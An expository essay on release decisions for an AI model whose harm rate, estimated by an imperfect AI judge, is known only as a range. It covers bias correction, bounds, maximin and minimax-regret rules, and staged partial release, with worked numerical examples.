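# Release decisions when an AI model's harm rate is known only as a range

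## How a harm rate comes to be a range

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually wants to know how often it will produce something harmful, such as usable instructions for a weapon or medical advice that could injure someone. The harm rate, written θ (theta), is the true share of the model's outputs in a given use that are harmful. Expert labels are expensive and a deployed model may produce millions of outputs, so developers use a second AI model, called a judge, to label many of the outputs as harmful or harmless.

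Judges make mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many, so a developer may know only that the harm rate lies somewhere between, say, 0.5% and 3.5%. If 0.5% would be acceptable and 3.5% would not, the evidence does not settle whether to release. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for such cases. Some consider only the worst harm rate the evidence allows, some compare how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative, and others assign probabilities to the possible harm rates and take an average. These rules can disagree about the same model, but applying any of them requires first working out the range from the judge's errors.

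### From flag rate to harm rate

The share of outputs that the judge labels harmful is the flag rate, p. It is tempting to report p as if it were the harm rate, and according to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reporting raw judge outputs with no correction and no confidence interval has become common practice. The trouble is that flags are a mixture. Some land on harmful outputs, and how many do so depends on the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The rest are false alarms, and their number depends on the judge's specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Adding the two sources together gives:

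p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

So p equals θ if the judge is perfect, or if by luck the misses and the false alarms cancel out. Otherwise p is off. To recover θ, collect the terms that contain it on one side:

p + specificity − 1 = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and then divide:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated harm rate is a fraction. Its numerator is the flag rate minus the rate at which the judge flags harmless outputs. Its denominator is the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. If those two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about harm.

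Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health survey in East Africa, in which a rapid HIV test came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. With those figures, the formula gives an estimated 2.4% of participants with HIV, less than half the raw rate. The test is fairly accurate, but nearly everyone who took it was uninfected, so a false-positive rate of about 3% produces more false positives than there are infections. Harmful outputs are usually rare too, so a judge that looks for them has the same problem.

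*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed this correction for AI judges. The corrected estimate is unbiased when it uses the judge's true sensitivity and specificity. In practice, evaluators don't know these values and must estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with trustworthy labels.

### Why the judge's accuracy is uncertain

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which people label a small set of outputs while the judge labels that set and a much larger one. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about ten harmful ones, and ten cases give only a very rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

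More labels would fix that, but a judge's accuracy on one set of outputs may still not carry over to another. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct rather than whether it is harmful, but the arithmetic is the same. The measure was sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The confidence interval around 0.094 extends below zero, so the judge may have done no better than chance on Gemma's answers. An evaluator who measured accuracy on Qwen's answers and reused it for Gemma would divide by a number about four times too large. In this case study, using one calibration for both models could even produce a confident estimate that the better model was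 the worse one.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the kind of output it grades. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded step-by-step records of AI agents doing tasks on the web. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the records and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. They did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop. Even so, the drop is large enough to worry anyone who plans to calibrate a judge on short exchanges and use it on long ones.

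A developer in this position can state limits within which sensitivity and specificity probably lie, then calculate the harm rates that follow. This is more candid than picking one plausible pair of values. For studies that lack validation data, Edwards and colleagues similarly suggest running the correction over a range of plausible values. They also think poor information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula.

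### The example and its range

In a hypothetical example, a judge flags 3.0% of a model's outputs. The developer is willing to assert only that the judge's sensitivity is between 70% and 95% and its specificity is between 97.5% and 99.5%.

In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) used the same sensitivity limits for Covid-19 tests, following an analysis on which Cornell University had based its reopening plans. He calculates a range for the share of people infected from the share of positive tests and the limits on sensitivity, and notes that the correction formula above can account for imperfect specificity.

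To find the ends of the range, it helps to see which way each figure pushes. Higher sensitivity means that fewer harmful outputs slipped past the judge, so the harm rate behind a given flag rate is lower. Higher specificity means that fewer of the flags are false alarms, so the harm rate is higher. The lower bound L therefore combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity:

L = (0.030 + 0.975 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.925 = 0.54%

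The upper bound U combines the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity:

U = (0.030 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.695 = 3.60%

The harm-rate range [L, U] contains every harm rate consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Here it runs from 0.54% to 3.60%, so the upper bound is more than six times the lower. At both bounds, the developer sees the judge flag 300 of 10,000 outputs. At the lower bound, 54 outputs are harmful, the judge catches 51 of them, and the other 249 flags are false alarms. At the upper bound, 360 are harmful, the judge catches 252 and misses 108, and only 48 flags are false alarms.

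The four extreme combinations give these harm rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.5% | 0.54% (L) |
| 70% | 97.5% | 0.74% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 2.65% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 3.60% (U) |

Most of the width of the harm rate's range comes from specificity, even though its limits are only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 25 for sensitivity. Changing specificity by one point moves the harm rate by 1 to 1.5 points, which is a lot when the harm rate is only a few percent. Ignoring false alarms would therefore be a serious mistake here. It would mean assuming a specificity of 100%, which would put the harm rate between 3.16% and 4.29% for the same flags.

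A judge's flag rate can rule out some values of its sensitivity and specificity. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that, for a judge that does better than chance, the corrected rate falls between 0 and 1 only if the flag rate lies between 1 − specificity and sensitivity. The example meets this condition, since 3.0% is between 2.5% and 70%. If the judge had flagged only 2.0% of outputs, a specificity of 97.5% would be impossible, because a judge with that specificity would flag 2.5% of outputs even from a completely harmless model. The developer would then have to drop the impossible values before computing L.

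The calculation also assumes that any value of sensitivity can occur with any value of specificity. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when evidence establishes how the two are related, ignoring that relationship makes the bounds wider than necessary. If the developer knew that the judge's sensitivity and specificity rose together in a straight line, from the worst pair to the best, the range would shrink to between 0.74% and 2.65%. But the opposite pattern seems at least as likely, since a stricter judge catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. The pairs that produce L and U fit that pattern, so the range would not change.

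Stoye argues against assuming limits on the share of negative medical test results that are correct, because such limits assume part of the answer. The equivalent for an AI model would be limits on the share of unflagged outputs that are harmless, which seems closer to what a developer wants to know. Earlier work on Covid-19 by Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye points out that under this assumption, no data could bring the upper bound on the infection rate below 40%. Limits on sensitivity and specificity, by contrast, do not restrict the harm rate until the flag rate is known.

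### Bounds in recent work on AI judges

Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. It means working out which values the data and credible assumptions allow, without adding assumptions just to get a single number. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) apply it to AI judges in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They first show that if nothing restricts the judge's errors, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the judge flags. For example, a judge might flag 3% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones, which would produce a 3% flag rate at every possible harm rate. Ruling this out requires outside knowledge of the judge. Adding more judges does not help by itself, because judges that share training data may also share errors.

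What does help is a floor under the judge's accuracy. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

with the results cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. They also prove that for a yes-or-no judge these bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same information. With floors of 70% and 97.5%, the invented model's harm rate would lie between 0.51% and 4.29%. The example's range is a little narrower because the developer also asserted ceilings.

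Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled for toxicity, of which 65.0% were toxic. They used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as judges. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, and it flagged 56.2% of the responses. Treating those accuracy figures as floors puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. The other two judges gave looser bounds, which did not narrow this range. Because this calculation treats the measured accuracies as exact, Chen and colleagues also ran a more cautious version that used lower confidence limits as the floors, which gave a range of 46.8% to 74.4%. Both ranges contain the true figure. The judges are models from 2023, and newer ones may well be more accurate, which would narrow the ranges. However, a model close to release would have a harm rate far lower than 65%, and when harm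 is rare, false alarms affect the estimate far more than they did here.

Ameur and colleagues also get a range, theirs from outputs on which nobody has checked the judge. In a simulated example, 20% of an agent's task attempts were of a kind that the calibration data did not cover. They let the success rate on those attempts be anything from 0% to 100%, which put the overall success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short attempts, which the calibration data did cover, gave a single estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

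Shen and colleagues bound a judge's errors but report a single failure rate rather than a range. They use the human labels to build intervals for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, then find the failure rate that best fits the data while keeping both rates within those intervals.

### Sampling uncertainty and identification uncertainty

So far the flag rate p has been exactly 3.0%, as if the developer had judged every output the model could produce. In practice, the developer estimates p from a sample. With 10,000 judged outputs, its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.17 percentage points. This is sampling uncertainty, which more data removes. The range from 0.54% to 3.60% expresses identification uncertainty, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*,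 traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the two problems by imagining that the researcher already knew the full probability distribution of the observations. Whatever the researcher still could not work out was a problem of identification.

If the developer runs the judge on a million more outputs, the standard error of the flag rate falls to about 0.017 points, and the developer can compute L and U to within a few hundredths of a point. But L and U are still 3.06 points apart. The new outputs have labels only from the judge, not from anyone who knows the truth, so they make the estimate of p more precise but add no information about sensitivity or specificity. Whatever the sample size, a flag rate of 3.0% could come from a model with a harm rate of 0.54% and a strict judge, or from a model with a harm rate of 3.60% and a lenient one.

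Suppose an evaluator assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy and wants a procedure that always reports an interval and captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that any such procedure must return the entire interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time, whatever the flags look like and however many there are.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what counts as data of the same kind. In the HIV survey, the corrected estimate of 2.4% had a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Testing more uninfected people would have reduced that error. Likewise, more human labels will narrow a developer's limits on specificity if they are wide only because the calibration set was small. But more labels on the old model's outputs won't help if the limits are wide because the judge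 may behave differently on the new model's outputs. For identification problems, Manski advises collecting better data rather than more of it, which for a judge means paying for trustworthy labels on the new model's outputs.

### Release or hold

Suppose each output of the released model brings a benefit b, and each harmful output also does damage c. If θ is the harm rate, releasing the model is worth b − cθ per output on average, and holding it back is worth 0. Releasing is therefore better when θ is below the break-even point, b/c. Here the break-even point serves as the release threshold τ (tau), the harm rate above which the model should not be released, though a threshold need not be a break-even point. In the example τ is 2%, so the damage from one harmful output equals the benefit of fifty outputs.

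If the developer knew θ, comparing it with the threshold would settle the decision. With a range there are three cases, which the example can illustrate using the same flag rate of 3.0% and the same limits on sensitivity. If the judge's specificity were known to be between 97.5% and 98%, the harm rate would lie between 0.54% and 1.47%. That whole range is below the threshold, so releasing would be the better choice. If the specificity were instead between 99.5% and 99.9%, the harm rate would lie between 2.65% and 4.15%, and holding would be better throughout the range. In both cases the developer can decide without knowing the exact harm rate because one action dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well at every harm rate in the range and strictly better at one or more of them.

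With the limits on the judge's specificity that the developer can defend, 97.5% to 99.5%, the harm rate's range straddles the threshold, with L below τ and U above it. Counting b as 1 and c as 50, releasing is worth 0.73 per output if the harm rate is 0.54% and −0.80 if it is 3.60%, so neither action dominates. Which action is better depends almost entirely on the specificity. Below about 98.4%, the harm rate is under 2% and the model should be released. Above about 98.9%, the harm rate is over 2% and the model should be held. In between, the answer also depends on the judge's sensitivity. The developer's limits allow all of these possibilities, and the flags fit each of them equally well. Choosing between release and hold therefore requires, in addition to the range and the payoffs, a rule for weighing a possible gain of 0.73 against a possible loss of 0.80.

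## The worst-case rule

Under the worst-case rule, the developer releases a model only if the upper bound U of its harm-rate range is at or below the release threshold τ. In the example, U is 3.60% and the threshold is 2%, so the developer holds the model back. The lower bound L does not affect the decision, which would be the same if L were 0% or 1.9%.

The rule comes from maximin, a principle for choosing under uncertainty. For each action, find the worst outcome it could lead to, then take the action whose worst outcome is best. Releasing is worth b − cθ per output, which falls as the harm rate rises, so its worst outcome is b − cU, at the top of the range. Holding is worth 0 whatever the harm rate. Releasing therefore does at least as well in the worst case when b − cU ≥ 0, which rearranges to

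U ≤ b/c = τ

In the example, the worst outcome of releasing the model is −0.80 per output, compared with 0 for not releasing it. Releasing it to only some users doesn't change the answer, because the worst outcome is still below 0 (−0.40 for half of users). Maximin therefore favours no release at all whenever U is above the threshold.

The developer can also apply the rule directly to the flag rate. Suppose a model's harm rate is 2%, right at the threshold. If the judge has the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity within the developer's limits (70% and 99.5%), it will flag 1.89% of the outputs. If it has the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, it will flag 4.35%. A flag rate of 1.89% or less therefore puts the whole range of possible harm rates at or below the threshold, and a flag rate above 4.35% puts the whole range above it. The worst-case rule allows release only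 when the flag rate is 1.89% or less, so it rules out releasing the model in the example, which has a flag rate of 3.0%.

### Reasons for caution

One argument for the rule is that some harms cannot be undone. A developer who holds a model back can still release it later if better evidence arrives, but cannot take back published weights, the numbers that anyone can copy to run the model. Withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers is easier, but it doesn't reverse the harm already done. The argument is strongest where the worst outcome is catastrophic and the benefit given up is modest, as with instructions for a weapon. It is weaker in the example, where the possible gain (0.73) and the possible loss (0.80) are about the same size and the figure for damage is already supposed to include permanent harm.

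Another argument is that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who picks the judge, knows the model and profits from the release, while other people bear much of the harm. If developers could release whenever the evidence was unclear, they would have a reason to keep it unclear. The worst-case rule instead gives them a reason to study their judge, since tighter limits on its errors can lower U but never raise it.

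The rule also needs no prior (a probability distribution over the possible harm rates). A developer and a regulator may disagree about how likely 3.60% is and still agree that it is consistent with the evidence. Manski similarly argues that research conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong assumptions can lead to sharp disputes. The two parties would still have to agree on the limits of the range and the threshold, but that is less to agree on than a whole distribution.

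Finally, the rule guarantees that no model released under it has a harm rate above 2%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are within the stated limits and the flag rate is exact. This guarantee doesn't require knowing where in the range the true rate lies.

### Guard bands

Engineers have a similar problem when they use imprecise instruments to decide whether a product meets a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide written jointly by international measurement bodies, sets out the standard ways to handle it. In one example, waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. Under simple acceptance, a sample passes if its measured value is 10 or less. But if a sample measures exactly 10, and errors are equally likely in both directions, there is about a 50% chance that the true value is over the limit.

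Guarded acceptance sets the pass mark below the limit, and the gap between the two is the guard band. A common width is twice the measurement's standard uncertainty. At that width, if the errors follow a normal distribution, an item that measures exactly at the pass mark has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

A lower pass mark reduces what OIML calls the consumer's risk, the probability that a bad item will pass, but increases the producer's risk, the probability that a good item will fail. The guide leaves the balance between them to business or policy, and sometimes avoiding wrongful failures takes priority. For example, if the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only for a reading of about 107 km/h or more. This rule, called guarded rejection, puts the burden of proof on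 the police.

The worst-case rule is a form of guarded acceptance, with a guard band wide enough to cover every judge error that the developer's limits allow. Its pass mark for the flag rate is 1.89%, so the developer would hold the model in the example, which has a flag rate of 3.0%. Under guarded rejection, the developer would hold the model only if the flag rate were above 4.35%, and so would release it. The decision therefore depends on whether the developer must show that the model is safe or someone else must show that it isn't.

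A possible middle course is simple acceptance, in which the developer compares its best estimate of the harm rate with the threshold. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British testing laboratories, allows this only with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if it weighs less than 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. UKAS considers a decision that takes no account of uncertainty worthless. The guidance also describes rules that allow a retest as a third outcome. In one example, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between leads to a retest, as does a measurement that is too uncertain. A developer could likewise test again when the harm rate's range straddles the threshold, provided that the retest includes new human labels.

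Harm-rate ranges differ from the waste water measurements because they come without a probability distribution. OIML assumes that the laboratory has corrected for known systematic errors and can describe the remaining uncertainty with a distribution. Without one, OIML warns, nothing definite follows about the chance of meeting a limit that falls inside the interval. A developer has no such distribution because the judge's false alarms are a systematic error of unknown size, and so can't claim anything like the engineers' 2.3%. The worst-case rule offers certainty if the ends of the range are right, but otherwise it gives no assurance.

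### A test that allows for the judge's errors

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a statistical test for certifying language models. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit and certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption, so the burden of proof is again on the developer.

First, the evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Next, the evaluator puts τ in place of θ in the formula for the flag rate, which gives τ′, the flag rate to expect from a model exactly at the limit. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%, τ′ is the 1.89% above. The evaluator then subtracts a margin for chance, which for a 5% error rate is 1.645 standard errors:

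cutoff = τ′ − 1.645 × √[ τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁ + (1 − τ)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀ ]

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, while n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The three terms cover chance errors in the flag rate and in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of the n outputs than the cutoff.

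Certifying a model that is over the limit is a Type I error (the consumer's risk), and refusing one that is under it is a Type II error (the producer's risk). According to the paper's abstract, the test controls Type I error in finite samples, but the theorem only caps the error at the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues also caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as harmful outputs usually are. The test kept to its 5% target in their experiments on toxic comments and hate speech, but failures there were common, with a true failure rate of 41% in one worked case.

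They also derive a condition for when the test is better than using the human labels alone. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2%, and the judge is in the middle of the developer's limits, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. The condition then fails by a wide margin, and at that sensitivity it would hold only if specificity were about 99.9%. It fails because estimating a false-alarm rate of 1.5% from a set of human labels is about as hard as estimating a harm rate of 1% from the same labels, and the judge's misses add further error. For rare harms, a developer may do better to test on human labels directly. If people labelled 149 random outputs and found none harmful, that would be enough to reject a harm rate of 2% at the 5% level, but a model with a harm rate of 0.5% would pass this test less than half the time.

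Small calibration sets can also mislead. In the case with the 41% failure rate, the limit was 30%, so the model should not have passed. People labelled 25 items, of which 8 were failures. The judge flagged all 8, but it also flagged 9 of the 17 correct items, for an estimated false-alarm rate of 52.9%. At that rate, a model right at the limit should have had a flag rate of 67.0%. The observed rate was only 44.7%, so the test certified the model, although a test using only the human labels would not have. A simple check would have revealed the problem, because a judge that flags all failures and 52.9% of correct items must flag at least 52.9% of items overall.

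Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators who already know something about a judge can restrict their estimates of its accuracy to a plausible range. In their experiments, this reduced Type II errors, especially with small calibration sets. But if the judge's true accuracy is outside that range, the Type I error rate can exceed the chosen level, so the researchers recommend the method only to evaluators who are highly confident in the range.

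In the running example, suppose the developer skips calibration and runs the test on 10,000 outputs, using the pessimistic limits of 70% and 99.5% as if they were the judge's true accuracy. The cutoff is then a flag rate of 1.67%. Now suppose the judge catches only half of the harmful outputs and the model's harm rate is 2.5%. The expected flag rate is 1.74%, and the test certifies this model about 29% of the time instead of at most 5%. With a million outputs, the cutoff rises to 1.87% and the test certifies the model almost every time. More data makes wrongful certification more likely because the test relies on a false assumption about the judge.

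### Why strict maximin never releases

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) studies a policymaker who chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using data that may not reveal which is better even in large samples. The policymaker commits in advance to a rule that assigns a decision to any possible data. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin choice. They call the maximin criterion ultra-pessimistic, a complaint they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

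The first condition is that the status quo is at least as good as the new policy in at least one possible state of the world. The second is that the worst value of the status quo across all such states equals its worst value across all possible states. The developer's case satisfies the first condition because, before any testing, a harm rate of 2% or more is possible. It satisfies the second because holding is worth 0 in every state.

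When the harm rate is 2% or more, nothing the developer does can be worth more than 0 on average, so no policy can have a worst case better than 0. Holding every model always gives exactly 0, so no policy has a better worst case.

Yet the developer in the example would release a model with a flag rate of 1.5%, because the developer looks for the worst case after seeing the data. At that flag rate, U is 1.44%, so releasing is worth at least 0.28 per output at every harm rate still consistent with the data. The theorem considers every harm rate that was possible before the data were collected, including those that the flags later rule out.

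If the flag rate were exact, the two approaches would not conflict. A policy of releasing whenever U is at or below τ would never release a model over the threshold, so its worst case would be 0, the same as for always holding. It would do better than always holding whenever it released a model below the threshold. The theorem shows that always holding is one maximin policy, but there can be others.

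Sampling error breaks the tie because, even with 10,000 outputs, a harmful model could by chance get few flags. If the developer's limits are right and the cutoff is 1.67%, the policy's worst expected result is a loss of less than 0.001 per output. Strict maximin still ranks the guaranteed 0 higher. Following it would mean giving up a gain of 0.75 per output on a model with a harm rate of 0.5%, which the policy would almost certainly release if the judge's specificity were 99.5%.

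A usable worst-case rule therefore has to compromise by assuming the worst case for the judge's accuracy while accepting a small probability of error from sampling, such as 5%. A critic could reasonably ask why the rule accepts some risk from sampling but none from the judge. The best answer is probably that the developer can calculate the chance of an unlucky sample, but not the chance that the judge's sensitivity is 70%.

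Montiel Olea and colleagues show that no other policy dominates always holding in their setting, where the data have normally distributed errors. They prove that when the data leave open which option is better, no policy dominates any other, even an eccentric one, because changing the chance of release helps in some states and hurts in others. When enough data would show which option is better, dominance can eliminate many policies.

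The second condition of the theorem matters more in practice, because holding is not always worth 0. Manski gives the example of a doctor who can either watch and wait or aggressively treat a patient at risk of illness. Waiting risks the illness and treating risks side effects, so neither is simply the cautious choice. Suppose that holding a new model means continuing to use an older one with the same benefits and a harm rate that could be as high as 5%. The worst outcome of holding is then 1 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.50, compared with −0.80 for releasing the new model. Releasing the new model is now the maximin choice, even though U is still above the threshold. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options could be arbitrarily bad, typically every policy is maximin, so the principle gives no guidance.

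### Lost benefits and pessimistic assumptions

Suppose that a model's harm rate is between 0% and 2.1%, and that releasing it could gain as much as 1.00 per output or lose as much as 0.05. Under the worst-case rule, the developer still holds the model back. Benefits affect the rule through the threshold τ. If each output were worth twice as much, τ would be 4% and the developer would release the model. But once the threshold is fixed, the rule does not depend on how much the developer might gain by releasing. Minimax regret, which counts a missed gain as a loss, is one response to this problem.

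When a developer holds a model back, people who would have benefited from it lose out. Manski describes a similar practice in medicine, where doctors keep using the standard treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that a new one is no different. Failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, so patients may miss out on a better treatment. Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that a developer with an upper bound of 2.1% needs only slightly better evidence to release. This is a good reply if the evidence is cheap and quick to get, but a poor one if the delay is long and the model would have done a lot of good.

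The other main objection is that U depends on the most pessimistic assumption about the judge that falls within the limits, however unlikely that assumption is. If one reviewer insists that the judge might catch only 50% of harmful outputs instead of 70%, U rises from 3.60% to 5.05%. If another thinks that 20% is conceivable, U rises to 12.8%. Somebody has to decide which possibilities are too remote to include, and that is a judgement about probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid. This is much simpler than specifying a full prior, but it can determine the outcome.

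Developers can also adjust the limits to get the answer they want. If the developer lowered the ceiling on specificity from 99.5% to 98.3%, U would fall to 1.90% and the model could be released. The developer would then be arguing that the judge can't be as accurate as the original ceiling allows.

However, outsiders can check this assumption. Harmless outputs are plentiful, and on 1,000 that people have labelled harmless, a judge with a specificity of 99.5% would raise about 5 false alarms, while one with 98.3% would raise about 17. That difference is usually enough to show which figure is closer to the truth, although establishing a firm ceiling would take more labels. The outputs would have to come from the model that the developer wants to release.

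## The minimax regret rule

Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts the benefits lost by holding a model back. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best available action would have achieved at the true harm rate. Releasing a model that turns out to be too harmful causes regret, and so does holding back a model that would have been fine. Since the developer doesn't know the true harm rate, it finds the largest regret each action could cause across the range, then picks the action with the smallest.

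The calculation is simplest with c, the damage from one harmful output, set to 1. The benefit per output, b, then equals τ, because τ = b/c, and releasing is worth τ − θ per output. Gains and losses are in percentage points of harm rate, and one point corresponds to 0.50 in the earlier payoffs, where c was 50.

If θ is below τ, releasing is the best action and holding gives up τ − θ. This is largest at the bottom of the range, where it equals τ − L. If θ is above τ, holding is the best action and releasing loses θ − τ, which is largest at the top of the range, where it equals U − τ. In the example, the regrets in percentage points are:

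| Action | Regret if the harm rate is 0.54% | Regret if the harm rate is 3.60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Hold | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |

Holding has the smaller figure, so the developer holds the model, though only narrowly. In general, releasing is at least as good when U − τ ≤ τ − L, which rearranges to

(L + U) / 2 ≤ τ

Under the minimax regret rule, the developer releases the model if the midpoint of the range is at or below the threshold. Here the midpoint is 2.07% and the threshold is 2%, so the developer doesn't release it. The rule uses the midpoint only because regret grows at the same rate on both sides of the threshold. It doesn't assume that harm rates near the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends.

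Any model that passes the worst-case rule also passes the minimax regret rule, because if U is at or below τ, so is the midpoint. But a model with a range from 0% to 2.1% fails the worst-case rule, while its midpoint is 1.05%, so the developer releases it under minimax regret.

The rule also works when holding has uncertain consequences. Manski gives the general version for two options, each with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose holding the new model means keeping an older one with the same benefits and a harm rate between 1% and 5%. The new model's harm rate could exceed the old one's by at most 3.60 − 1 = 2.60 percentage points, and the old one's could exceed the new one's by at most 5 − 0.54 = 4.46 percentage points. The developer should therefore switch to the new model.

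### Releasing to a share of users

In the running example, the judge flagged 300 of 10,000 outputs. If it had flagged 294, the midpoint would have been just below 2% and the developer would have released the model to everyone. It seems odd for the release decision to depend on six flags, and a developer who can release the model to only some users can avoid this.

Suppose the developer releases the model to a share s of users and withholds it from the rest. If the harm rate is at L, the users without the model miss out, and the regret is (1 − s)(τ − L). If the harm rate is at U, the users with the model bring a net loss, and the regret is s(U − τ). Raising s makes the first regret smaller and the second larger, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

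s(U − τ) = (1 − s)(τ − L)

Solving for s gives the best share:

s = (τ − L) / (U − L)

In the example, the share is 1.46 / 3.06, or 48%. The largest regret is 0.76 points, about half what it would be under full release or no release. With six fewer flags, the share would rise from 48% to 50%, so a small change in the evidence leads to a small change in the decision.

Manski calls this approach diversification. He argues that a planner who treats everyone alike is fully exposed to one of two possible errors. Releasing to everyone risks releasing a bad model, and holding risks withholding a good one. With a partial release, the developer is sure to make one of these errors, but it affects only some users and is therefore smaller. Maximin, by contrast, never favours splitting the users in the example.

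Extreme assumptions about the judge still matter, as they do under the worst-case rule, but being too cautious shrinks the release instead of preventing it. The share falls to 32% if the judge might catch only 50% of harmful outputs, and to 12% if it might catch only 20%.

### Adaptive approval of new drugs

A share of 48% makes more sense as a first stage than as a permanent policy. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, considers a planner who treats a new group of people in each period. While it is unclear which of two treatments is better, the planner splits each group between them and adjusts the split as evidence accumulates. He suggests that regulators could permit partial marketing of a new drug while long-term trials continue. The regulator would let more people receive the drug as evidence of its benefit grew stronger, and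 would make a final decision once there was enough evidence.

Manski expects this to give companies more reason to produce strong evidence and to reduce the damage from mistakes in approval. The ideal, according to slides on the proposal published by the National Academies, is to randomly assign all patients to either the old treatment or the new drug. Limited-term sales licences are second best, presumably because doctors and patients would then choose who gets the drug, making its effects harder to measure.

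An AI developer may find the ideal version easier to carry out than a drug regulator would, because the developer can randomly assign accounts to the old or the new model. Suppose it gives the new model to 48% of users and pays experts to label a sample of the outputs. If the labels show that the judge's specificity is between 97.5% and 98.5%, and the flag rate is still 3.0%, U falls to 2.19% and the share of users who should get the new model rises to 88%. If they show that specificity is between 98.5% and 99.5%, L rises to 1.60% and the share falls to 20%. Without expert labels, a staged release would limit the size of the error but wouldn't narrow the range of possible harm rates.

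The blog Healthcare Economist objects that limiting a drug's sale is hard to justify if the drug is beneficial, and so is selling it at all if it is potentially harmful. This objection mostly applies to partial approval of a drug whose effects are already known, while the proposal covers the period before they are known. The blog's other objection, that longer trials would make drug development even more expensive, is harder to answer. Expert labels are also expensive, and a developer would have to keep paying for them throughout the staged release.

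Another concern is fairness, since similar people get different treatment. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses the possibility that society prefers equal treatment for its own sake. Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of getting the new model, but some people still get the worse one. This unequal treatment matters more when a model gives medical advice than when it suggests restaurants.

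### When partial release doesn't work

The formula assumes that releasing a model to 48% of users brings 48% of the benefit and 48% of the harm, and that the developer can enforce the limit. The second assumption fails for open weights, because the developer can't confine published weights to 48% of users or lower the share later. A developer who plans to publish the weights can still run a staged release on its own servers first.

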